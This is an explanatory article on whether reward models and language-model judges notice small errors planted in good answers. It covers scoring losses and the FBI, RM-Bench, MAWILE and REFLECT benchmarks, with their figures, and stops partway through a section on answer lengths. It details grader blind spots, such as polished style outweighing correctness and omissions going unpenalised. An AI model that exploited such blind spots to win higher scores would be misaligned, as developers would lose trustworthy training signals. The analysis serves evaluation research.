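# Do reward models notice small errors planted in good answers?

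## What a reward model scores, and how a planted-error test works

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and rates the answer's quality, usually with one number. It stands in for human readers, who can compare tens of thousands of answers but cannot grade every answer produced during a training run.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training method that was standard when ChatGPT appeared. Developers first tune a language model on about 10,000 examples of questions and answers. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step with InstructGPT, the model that established the method. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far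 from the model they started with. Developers also use reward models without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and only the best are used in the next round of training. A developer can also score several answers to a user's question and show the user only the top-scoring one.

Automatic checkers have partly replaced reward models in mathematics and code. But the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the textbook treats as its best-documented case, still uses preference-based reward models for general requests and checkers for reasoning problems. There is no unit test for a wrong date in a history answer, so if the reward model gives that answer the same score as a correct one, nothing in this part of training pushes the model toward the right date.

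Planted-error tests measure this weakness directly. A researcher takes a good answer, puts a small error into it and checks whether the score falls.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest kind of reward model is the scalar reward model. A language model processes the prompt and answer together, and a linear projection turns the last layer's internal representation into one number, as *RRC* (2026) describes. The model gives no written reasoning, so researchers have only the score to judge whether it registered an error. Some scalar models first predict several ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then combine them using weights.

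A language-model judge reads the answer, often writes a critique, and ends with a written grade or verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes judges that write critiques from a hybrid that writes none and takes its score from the probability of a particular output token. Judges can grade one answer without seeing the alternative (pointwise scoring) or compare two answers side by side. Side-by-side comparison makes a planted error easier to notice because the changed word is the only difference between the two texts, which is rarely the case in ordinary use.

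Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the common form as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1…s_t)). The model f takes the problem x and the steps up to step t as input, and the sigmoid function σ converts its output to a score between 0 and 1. Scoring each step allows a sharper test. If the error is planted in step four of nine, the scores should stay high for the first three steps and drop at the fourth.

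The last kind is a by-product. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on human preferences with no separate reward model, yet the trained model defines one. Its implicit reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

where π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model (normally the one from which training started) and β a constant. In words: how much more probable has training made this answer? *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares implicit with explicit reward models that share the same data, loss and base language model and differ only in how they compute the number. The computation bears on small errors. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so swapping one word changes that word's term and, less directly, the terms of the words after it.

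### What the training loss fixes

Scalar models usually learn from pairs. A person reads a prompt and two answers and chooses one. The loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference in strength:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

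The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and to 0.05 if it leads by three, and it rises to 1.31 if the rejected answer leads by one point. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally therefore have the most influence on training.

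Rearranging the formula shows that the difference between two scores is the log-odds of preference. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where volunteers compare videos, gives the usual interpretation that an item scores one point above another if it is e times (about 2.7 times) more likely to be rated better. An item that scores one point higher therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%.

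The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and 50 to the score of every answer to another leaves the loss unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt, and every comparison within a prompt has the same result under r and r′. A score of 4.5 has no agreed meaning on its own. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality and recommends testing on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour.

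A per-prompt offset in a reward model's scores can carry information even when the training loss doesn't constrain it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models, subtracted from each score the model's average on separate reference answers to the same prompt, and then kept the top 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts. The subtraction doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank, but it made the selected answers worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a human rating scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops were for models with pairwise training, so those models had learned something about quality across prompts even though their loss didn't require it. Planted-error tests don't depend on such learning, because all the versions they compare answer the same prompt.

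Some scalar models instead use a regression loss to predict the ratings that people gave to single answers. Their scores are on the same scale as the ratings, and the gap between two scores is not a log-odds.

### The test, step by step

The test starts from a clean answer, one in which a careful reader would find no faults. The researcher, or more often a language model under instruction, creates the corrupted answer by planting one error, such as a different year, a dropped "not", or a wrong unit. The rest should stay word for word the same, so that a change in score can only come from the edit. Natural errors, which a model makes without being told to, are harder to isolate because the faulty answer usually differs from the good one in many other ways.

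Someone then has to verify that the edit is an error. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, used GPT-4-Turbo to plant errors and had students who knew the field check every one. Some edits had not followed the instruction. In other cases, GPT-4-Turbo had explained the error but then left it out of the answer. Without the check, the test would have counted a grader that correctly deducted nothing as having missed an error.

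The next step is to make a control edit, a harmless change of the same kind and size as the planted error. If the planted error replaces a word with a wrong one, the control replaces a word with a synonym. The grader scores the clean answer, the corrupted answer and the control. An error-count test plants two, three or more errors in the same answer.

The most direct measure is the reward gap, which is the clean answer's score minus the corrupted answer's. A positive gap means the error lowered the score. Gaps are hard to compare across models because one model's scores may spread over two points and another's over twenty, though dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores helps. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem by ignoring the gap's size. It is the share of pairs in which the clean answer scores higher. Chance is 50%, and the usual formula counts a tie as a failure. The tie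 rule hardly affects a scalar model that outputs many decimals, but it matters a great deal for a judge that grades from 1 to 5 and gives both versions a 4. For judges, researchers therefore often report the share of scores that the error left unchanged.

The remaining measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of control edits that lower the score. It needs careful interpretation for scalar models because almost any edit changes the score a little, and a harmless one may well lower it as often as raise it. The test should therefore compare the size of the drops after errors with the size of the drops after control edits.

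Without controls, a useless grader can get a perfect result. A grader that takes a point off for any change to the clean answer would always have a reward gap of 1, its pairwise accuracy would be 100%, and it would leave no corrupted answer's score unchanged. Only its false-alarm rate, also 100%, would show that it can't tell errors from other changes. A milder version of this problem could arise in practice if editing leaves a text slightly less smooth than the original, because a model that scores smoothness would then appear to catch factual errors.

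Doddapaneni and colleagues found a judge that marked down most edited answers, whether or not the edit introduced an error. In one setup, they showed each judge the clean answer as a reference and counted how often it still gave an edited answer full marks. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, gave full marks to only 1% to 5% of corrupted answers, depending on the kind of task, which made it the best judge in the comparison by that measure. But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits. GPT-4-Turbo missed more factual errors (11%, against Llama's 1%) but gave full marks to 63% of the harmless edits. If we subtract the percentage of harmless edits marked down from the percentage of factual errors caught, GPT-4-Turbo scores 52 points (89 − 37) and Llama scores 12 (99 − 87). This comparison is rough, because the same pool of harmless edits was used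 for every kind of error, and some were paraphrases, which can change far more words than a wrong date does. Still, it is hard to explain a 40-point gap that way.

### Schrödinger's cat, scored three times

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that sets subtle errors against polished style, includes a short example. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shut in a box with a radioactive atom counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer is one sentence saying that the story illustrates quantum superposition, the combination of several states in one system. The corrupted answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", the linking of one particle's state to another's. A third version keeps the error and adds the clause "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a scalar reward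 model with eight billion parameters, scored the answers.

| Version | Score | Correct sentence's lead | Preference for the correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 4.48 | – | – |
| One-word error | 4.47 | 0.01 | 50.2% |
| One-word error plus closing clause | 4.66 | −0.18 | 45.5% |

The one-word error lowers the score by 0.01, from 4.48 to 4.47. Read as log-odds, that difference gives the correct answer a probability of σ(0.01), or about 0.502, of being preferred, which is barely better than chance. Pairwise accuracy still counts the pair as a full success because the correct answer scored higher. A change of hardware may be enough to erase so small a margin. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three reward models on another type of graphics processor and at another numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. At a correlation of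 0.9996, a score typically shifts by about 3% of the standard deviation of the scores, which is more than 0.01 for any model whose standard deviation exceeds about a third of a point.

The longer wrong version scores 0.18 higher than the correct sentence, which corresponds to a preference of about 54.5% for the wrong answer. That preference is mild, but a system that picks the highest-scoring candidate ignores the margin and would pick the wrong answer here every time. The longer version also scores 0.19 higher than the shorter wrong version, so seven words of padding raise the score nineteen times as much as the error lowers it.

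Liu and colleagues attribute the preference to length. That is plausible, but the three sentences cannot establish it because the controls are missing. One control would be the correct sentence with the same closing clause. A score near 4.67 would show that the clause adds 0.19 whether or not the sentence is true. Another would be the correct sentence with a harmless one-word swap, which is needed to tell whether the 0.01 change comes from the error or from editing the sentence at all.

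The percentages 50.2% and 54.5% illustrate how to read a gap between scores, but the model was not trained to produce those probabilities. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the model in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained it by regression on human ratings of separate qualities and combined these with fixed weights, so its final scores do not come from the Bradley-Terry loss. The order of the scores and how close they are do not depend on reading the gaps as probabilities.

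The physics is also slightly debatable. The sentence goes on to describe superposition, so "entanglement" is the wrong label. But the cat's fate in the thought experiment depends on the atom's, and physicists do describe the two as entangled. A grader who knows quantum mechanics well would have some reason to penalize the error only lightly, which is an argument for having specialists do the vetting.

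Scalar models can score an answer much lower because of a small factual error. The public model card for LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, a related model built on a different base, shows scores for two answers to a question about the output range of a sigmoid node in a neural network. The correct answer, "between 0 and 1", scores 12.44, while "between -1 and 1" scores 2.33. If the gap of ten points is read as log-odds, it means odds of more than 20,000 to one in favor of the correct answer. This example may not be representative, though, because developers choose what goes on their model cards and introductory courses cover the range of the sigmoid.

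## Twenty-two kinds of planted flaw shown to language-model judges

Doddapaneni and colleagues call their benchmark FBI, short for finding blind spots with an interpretable checklist. Its prompts come mostly from six public test sets and range from time-management advice to school mathematics. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then planted flaws of 22 kinds in its answers, with separate instructions for each kind. Seventeen graduate students checked the edited answers and counted an edit as an error only if they thought the answer deserved a lower score because of it. That left 1,884 corrupted answers.

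The benchmark also has 516 control edits. Some are edits that GPT-4-Turbo generated as errors but the students judged harmless. The others are paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked only a sample of the paraphrases, so a few may have lost or changed a fact.

The corrupted answers fall into four groups. In 483, a fact is wrong or missing, and in 494 the flaw is in a calculation or other reasoning. Another 528 have flaws in the writing, such as in the spelling or the order of events. The remaining 379 don't follow the instruction, for example by ignoring a requested format.

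### Three definitions of a miss

In the simplest set-up, the judge grades one answer at a time, and a miss is a corrupted answer that the judge does not mark down. Doddapaneni and colleagues tried five prompts for this set-up. One asks for only a score, and another asks for a score and an explanation. Of the other three, one adds a grading rubric, one names a single quality to grade (hallucination, for factual questions), and one does both.

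In the second set-up, the judge sees the clean and the corrupted answer together and may call them equally good. It compares them twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges tend to favor an answer for its position. The judge succeeds only if it chooses the clean answer both times. A judge that picked one of the two answers at random would succeed 25% of the time, and one that always picked the first answer would never succeed.

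In the third set-up, which uses the clean answer as a reference, a judge misses the flaw if it gives the flawed answer full marks (10 out of 10). This rule is lenient because a judge that gives the flawed answer a 9 passes, even if it would have given the clean answer a 9 too.

GPT-4-Turbo was the best judge in the first two set-ups. Its results were:

| How GPT-4-Turbo graded | Factual errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | False alarms on harmless edits |
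|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 67% | 22% | 17% |
| Score and explanation | 54% | 25% | 29% |
| Same, with a rubric | 73% | 33% | 4% |
| Same, grading one named quality | 74% | 38% | 4% |
| Same, with rubric and named quality | 76% | 37% | 3% |
| Side by side, with rules and a named quality | 42% | 32% | 28% |
| With the clean answer as reference | 11% | 4% | 37% |

In the side-by-side row, any verdict other than a tie counts as a false alarm. The 38% for reasoning comes from the paper's counts (186 of 494), although its summary table lists 43%.

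In the side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo hardly ever missed an error by preferring the corrupted answer. It saw each of the 483 factual pairs in both orders and chose the clean answer both times in 278 pairs and the corrupted answer both times in 2. It rated 68 pairs equal and gave conflicting verdicts on 128. The 32% miss rate for reasoning is slightly favorable to the model because it leaves out 50 of the 494 pairs, for which the published counts contain no verdict. If those count as misses, the rate is 39%.

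With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 53 of the factually corrupted answers, and in 36 of those the flaw was a missing fact. Of the 414 answers that contained a false statement, 17 got full marks, or 4%. A shortened answer contains no false statement, so the judge has to notice what is missing, and it often failed to do so even when given the complete answer. These figures also rest on a lenient rule that counts only full marks as a miss. Another 108 factually corrupted answers got a 9, and counting those as misses would raise the factual miss rate from 11% to 33%. It is hard to say which cut-off is fairer, because the judge also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless edits. Developers have no such reference answer for many of the open-ended requests that judges grade.

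### Which flaws make up the headline figure

Doddapaneni and colleagues report that judges missed the drop in quality in over 50% of cases on average. GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate depends on the prompt. Averaged over the four groups of flaws, it misses just under half with the three best prompts without a reference, and between 56% and 69% with the other seven.

The kind of flaw makes a larger difference. These are the miss rates when GPT-4-Turbo graded one answer at a time and explained its score:

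| Planted flaw | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Poland → London | 51% |
| Related but wrong term | electricity → magnetism | 51% |
| Wrong number | 1987 → 1887 | 59% |
| Negated fact | will have → won't have | 46% |
| Added false fact | a new, plausible claim | 56% |
| Removed fact | a key fact missing | 64% |
| Calculation slip | 2 + 3 = 5 → 2 + 3 = 6 | 23% |
| Wrong formula | πr² → 2πr | 22% |
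| Wrong units | an incorrect unit in the solution | 21% |
| Number miscopied from the question | a different starting value | 14% |
| Wrong final answer | correct working, wrong last line | 44% |

Pooled across the ten kinds in the table that make a statement or a calculation wrong (all but the removed facts), the judge missed 38% of flaws, compared with 58% across the other twelve kinds. Spelling mistakes (80% missed), events out of order (75%) and unwarranted assumptions about the instruction (85%) raise the average. A reader who cares only about truth could fairly ignore spelling mistakes, but they don't explain the headline result, since the judge also missed 53% of the false statements in factual answers.

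GPT-4-Turbo was much better at catching reasoning errors than factual ones, probably because it can check a sum using only the text, while spotting a wrong year requires outside knowledge. The exception was a wrong final answer after correct working. The judge may have based its verdict mostly on the derivation and given little weight to the last line.

GPT-4-Turbo usually preferred answers with unwarranted assumptions added, perhaps because spelling out extra assumptions makes an answer look more thorough. Shown both versions side by side with the rules and a named quality, it chose the corrupted answer both times in 65 of 81 pairs, compared with 6 of about 1,800 pairs across the other 21 kinds of flaw. Its choices here differed from the students' view of what makes a good answer, which shouldn't count as the same failure as overlooking a wrong date.

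The students also had an easier job than the judges. Their vetting tool highlighted every difference between the two versions, so they only had to decide how much a known error mattered. A judge grading a single answer had to find the error first.

### Rubrics, coarse scales and errors that judges noticed

Adding a rubric to the explanation prompt raised the share of factual errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed from 54% to 73%. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make a judge more thorough overall without helping it detect subtler errors.

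But the rubric also cut false alarms from 29% to 4%. Subtracting false alarms from factual errors caught, as before, gives the plain prompt 17 points (46 − 29) and the rubric prompt 23 (27 − 4). On reasoning errors, the plain prompt gets 46 and the rubric prompt 63. The rubric helped by this rough measure, but it clearly also made the judge less willing to change a score, whether or not the change was justified.

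Some of the plain prompt's false alarms may be noise, since a judge can give the same text different scores each time. Doddapaneni and colleagues report no repeat grading of unedited answers, so we can't tell how many. Noise would also inflate the catch rate, because a corrupted answer whose score drops by chance counts as a catch even if the judge did not detect the error.

A coarse scale is another reason for scores not to change. The rubric prompts used a scale from 1 to 3, so the smallest possible deduction was half the range. A judge may well not deduct that much for one wrong number in a long, otherwise good answer. Widening the scale to 1–5 improved detection only slightly. A coarse scale also can't explain the misses in the side-by-side set-up, where the judge picks one answer without giving scores. It probably explains part of the difference between the plain and rubric prompts,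 but little of the failure they share.

The judge's explanations can help distinguish errors it didn't notice from errors it noticed but didn't penalize. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the cases in which the score had not changed and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the explanation reported any mistake. When the judge had used the plain prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo found a reported mistake in the explanations for 21 of 260 factual errors and 47 of 124 reasoning errors. When the prompt had told the judge to look for hallucination, GPT-3.5-Turbo found one for 111 of 356 factual errors.

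The plain prompt and the hallucination prompt give similar totals when mentions are counted along with deductions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo deducted points for 220 factual errors and mentioned a mistake without deducting points in 21 more cases, 241 in total. With the hallucination prompt, it made 127 deductions and 111 such mentions, 238 in total. The judge apparently noticed about as many errors either way but lowered the score less often with the hallucination prompt. A training method that uses only the score would lose those 111 findings. With the rubric, deductions and mentions total only 162, so the judge either noticed fewer errors or mentioned fewer of those it noticed.

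These counts are approximate because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, not just the planted one. A complaint about a lack of detail, for example, might also have appeared in the explanation for the clean answer.

### The other judges of 2024

Without a reference, the other general models did worse than GPT-4-Turbo. When asked for a score and an explanation, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of factual errors and Claude 3 Opus missed 84%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct missed 87%, based on the published counts. The paper prints 95%, but some percentages in that table exceed 100, so the counts are safer to use. GPT-4-Turbo may have had an advantage because it wrote both the answers and the errors. To plant a factual error deliberately, it had to start from a fact it treated as true, and the other judges may not have learned the same facts.

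When given a reference, Llama went from worst to apparently best at catching errors, but it rarely gave full marks even to harmless edits. Its usual mark for a good answer seems to have been a 9, and it also gave a 9 to 56% of the factually corrupted answers. If a catch had required a score below 8, Llama would have caught only 20% of those answers, while GPT-4-Turbo would have caught 53%.

Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade, did poorly even with a reference answer. With a general rubric and a scale from 1 to 5, it gave full marks to 46% of the answers with factual errors. A rubric written for the task raised that to 62%, but lowered the figure for reasoning errors from 18% to 12%. The model gave full marks to only 38% of answers with harmless edits, so it was more likely to give a perfect score to an answer with a wrong fact. The harmless edits came from all four groups of tasks,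 which may explain some of this difference.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Later studies planted different flaws in different answers, so their miss rates aren't exactly comparable with those from 2024. The closest match to FBI is *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool that edits answers, questions and grading instructions to test how a judge responds. The researchers took 250 items from MT-Bench, one of FBI's six prompt sources, and asked judges for scores from 1 to 10. Two other language models wrote the damaging edits, and a separate model rejected edits that didn't do the intended damage.

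GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, missed 35% to 37% of these flaws, depending on which model wrote them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also from 2026, missed 31% to 35%. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, missed about half. GPT-4-Turbo missed 48% of all FBI flaws with its plain explanation prompt. The larger new judges look better than that, but they were tested on a different mix of flaws. The tool's catalogue includes false claims, broken formatting, needless refusals, and demands added to the question that the original answer doesn't meet. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught none of the formatting flaws.

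Hassell and colleagues also graded unedited items repeatedly, which makes false alarms easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Luna's score changed on 2% to 3% of those repeats and after about 6% of harmless edits. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 4% to 5% and 12%. Their scoring rule somewhat favors the judges, because any drop in score counted as catching a flaw, but a harmless edit had to move the score by more than one point to count as a false alarm.

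Rubrics can still make scores unreliable. Reordering the grading criteria changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on 15.9% of items, compared with 4.0% when the grading was repeated with no changes. One answer's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

Hassell and colleagues also tested the coarsest scale, a verdict of correct or incorrect, on solutions to school mathematics problems. The two larger judges gave the right verdict on 96% to 98% of the original solutions but changed it for only 41% to 68% of the damaged ones. That seems worse than GPT-4-Turbo's 75% on FBI's reasoning errors. But some kinds of damage in the catalogue, such as an unsupported remark, can leave a solution correct, and a judge with only two verdicts cannot make a small deduction.

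A harder test, *Time to REFLECT* (2026), plants flaws in the work of research agents, systems that search for sources over many steps and then write a long report. An editing model rewrote one passage in each of 200 reports, and two people checked every pair of original and edited reports. The judges scored each version separately, and a tie counted as a failure. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best judge, scored the original higher in 47.5% of pairs. GPT-5.4 did so in 38%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.5%.

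Because all the judges in that test scored the same reports, it is better evidence of progress than a comparison with FBI. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, succeeded in 9.5% of pairs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 4.5%. The newer judges do far better than both but still usually fail to separate the two versions. One reason may be that the original reports had other flaws, since the checks established only that they lacked the planted one. A judge that finds several other problems in both versions may reasonably give them the same low score.

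Judges can differ greatly in false alarms even when they catch errors about equally well. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) planted defects in program code and compared judges from four model families. The OpenAI, DeepSeek and Claude judges had detection scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and the Gemini judge scored 0.75. Yet the Claude judge reacted to 1 of 129 harmless code changes, while the DeepSeek judge reacted to 27 of 180. One of those changes, a rewrite that provably doesn't change the program's behavior, lowered the score the DeepSeek judge gave by 0.124 on average.

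Judges also still have trouble with missing material. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini all gave too much credit to chains of reasoning from which the researchers had deleted middle steps.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, compared ordinary judges, which give an answer a single overall grade, with a method that splits the answer into claims and checks each against a reference answer. They made five versions of each answer to 100 questions that people had typed into Google, ranging from a correct paraphrase to a heavily corrupted version. They then measured the correlation between corruption and score, where −1 means that every further step of corruption lowered the score. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.86 as an ordinary judge. The correlation was −0.94 when the same model only split the answers into claims and a small specialized model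 checked them. The ordinary judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025, so checking claims separately may have a smaller advantage over the strongest judges of 2026.

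## RM-Bench: subtle errors set against polished style

RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in October 2024, mostly tests reward models that give only a number. It adds a difficulty that FBI lacks, because the wrong answer may be better presented than the correct one. Earlier reward model benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a grader could choose correctly just by recognizing the strong model's writing. In most of RM-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer, and each comes in three styles.

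### Where the wrong answers come from

Only the chat part of the benchmark contains planted errors. Liu and colleagues started from AlpacaEval, a public set of open-ended questions, and kept 519 that call for factual knowledge. They had GPT-4o answer each question and then insert factual errors into a copy of its answer. People checked that the clean answer was accurate and that the corrupted copy contained the error, and they dropped the question if either check failed. That left 183 questions, about a third of the 519.

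The paper's dataset table lists 129 chat items, though, not 183. The published chat scores fit the larger number. Each item contributes three comparisons to each difficulty level, so 183 items make 549 comparisons, and one reported score, 33.88%, matches 186 out of 549. With 129 items, no whole number out of the 387 comparisons gives 33.88%. Later users seem to have the smaller set. *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward-model design, puts the benchmark at 1.33 thousand items, which is closer to the total with 129 chat items (1,327) than to the total with 183 (1,381). Chat scores from 2024 and from later papers may therefore cover different questions.

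The errors in math and code are natural ones. GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers took one attempt that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For math the check was the known answer, and for code it was a set of unit tests. This produced 529 math pairs and 228 code pairs. (The paper reports only 447 math prompts, so either some prompts supplied more than one pair or one of the numbers is wrong.)

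One code problem requires a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. Its longer versions add the false claim that this function rounds halves away from zero. Finding the error without running the code requires knowing how Python rounds halves. The correct and wrong answers also differ in other ways because GPT-4o wrote each from scratch, and any of those differences can affect the score.

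The 441 safety pairs test whether a grader prefers a refusal when the request is harmful and a helpful answer when the request only sounds harmful.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

By default, GPT-4o writes detailed answers in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues used these answers as the most elaborate style. They then had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarize that version to make a concise one. Each question has three correct and three wrong versions, and pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives a 3 by 3 matrix of nine pairs.

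Suppose a reward model gives the concise correct answer 3 points, adds a point for each step up in style, and takes off half a point for the error. These invented scores fill the matrix for one question as follows:

| | Wrong, concise (2.5) | Wrong, detailed (3.5) | Wrong, Markdown (4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (3.0) | right (normal) | wrong (hard) | wrong (hard) |
| Correct, detailed (4.0) | right (easy) | right (normal) | wrong (hard) |
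| Correct, Markdown (5.0) | right (easy) | right (easy) | right (normal) |

Normal accuracy is the mean of the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the mean of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy is the mean of the three above it, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In this example, easy and normal accuracy are 100%, hard accuracy is 0%, and the average is 67%. In the real benchmark, each cell holds the percentage of questions on which the correct answer scored higher.

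The model in the example penalizes every error. It fails the hard comparisons because each step up in style adds a point, while the error subtracts only half a point. If the error subtracted 1.5 points, the model would get two of the three right and fail only where the styles are two steps apart. Hard accuracy therefore depends on the size of the error penalty relative to the effect of style, and low hard accuracy doesn't prove that the model missed the error.

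Every hard comparison, such as a concise correct answer against a wrong one in Markdown, has an easy counterpart with the styles swapped. If errors don't affect a model's scores and it scores the more elaborate answer higher 90% of the time, it gets 90% of the easy comparisons right and 10% of the hard ones. The two figures add up to 100% however strong the style preference is, so the midpoint between easy and hard accuracy is 50% for any model that ignores errors. Its normal accuracy is also 50%. A model that penalizes every error can also have a midpoint of 50% if its style preference is very strong, as in the matrix above, but its normal accuracy is high. Together, the midpoint and normal accuracy give a fair idea of whether a model responds to errors at all.

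### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues published full results for 36 reward models. Four of them show how different the patterns can be:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy–hard midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 67.8 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 63.5 |
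| Tulu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 | 51.3 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model from the Chinese company Skywork AI, had the highest average accuracy, 70.1% over the three difficulty levels. Its hard accuracy, averaged over the four domains, was 46.6%. That became the benchmark's best-known number, and many readers have probably taken it for the overall score. The paper's abstract describes it as the "average performance" of state-of-the-art models under style interference, although it comes from only one model. Liu and colleagues kept that wording for their talk at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

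The 46.6% figure also overstates how well the model notices small errors, because it includes the safety pairs, which have little to do with such errors. The model's hard accuracy was about 93% on those pairs, but only 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, an average of 31% across the three. Nemotron-340B, a much larger model from Nvidia, reached 48% on the same three domains.

Of the 36 models, 26 had an overall hard accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing, and Liu and colleagues warn that such models may mislead a language model in training. The warning is reasonable for cases where the wrong answers are the more polished ones. A score below chance means that style outweighed correctness more often than not, and a model can score that low while still responding to errors. In math, Skywork's model had an easy accuracy of 87.6%, the midpoint between its easy and hard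 accuracy was 58%, and its normal accuracy was 66%, so it responded weakly to errors. In code, the midpoint was 53% and normal accuracy was 57%, so it barely responded to them.

The chat results are the most informative about planted errors. When both answers had the same style, Skywork's model scored the clean one higher in 80% of comparisons. That fell to 34% when the corrupted answer had the more elaborate style. The model was therefore much better at scoring factual errors than the headline result suggests, as long as presentation didn't interfere.

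The Tulu model in the last row judges almost entirely on style. Its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. Its normal accuracy and its midpoint are both only a few points above 50%.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model from the Korean company Upstage that yields an implicit reward through DPO, shows the opposite pattern, doing better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Its hard accuracy of 69.4% was the second-highest of all, but a model could score well at this level by preferring plain or short answers, without any special skill at finding errors. A model that always chose the more concise answer would score 100%. SOLAR's midpoint is four points lower than that of Skywork's model.

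DPO may contribute to such preferences. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens (words or pieces of words), so a small average gain or loss per token grows with the length of the answer. The training data can determine whether it is a gain or a loss. Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with scalar models trained on the same four datasets. The DPO models had average accuracies 2 to 5 points higher, but their hard accuracy ranged from 25% to 70%, depending on the data. With one dataset, the DPO model's hard accuracy was 20 points lower than the scalar model's. Without the reference model in the formula, the DPO models did worse than the scalar ones on all four datasets.

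A reward model with several outputs can rate correctness and verbosity separately, as Nemotron-340B does, but this helps little if the correctness rating doesn't reflect whether the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues plotted Nemotron-340B's two ratings and found that correctness clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain. In math and code, the correctness ratings of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

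Liu and colleagues also report that RM-Bench scores correlate moderately with the performance of language models trained on the rewards (r = 0.55, p = 0.07), although the correlation is based on only four reward models.

### Longer wrong answers and richer long answers

Normal accuracy should show how well a model detects errors when style is equal. The average lengths of the answers, in tokens, suggest that the chat comparisons are not quite equal:

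| Domain | Concise, correct / wrong | Detailed, correct / wrong | Markdown, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Math | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

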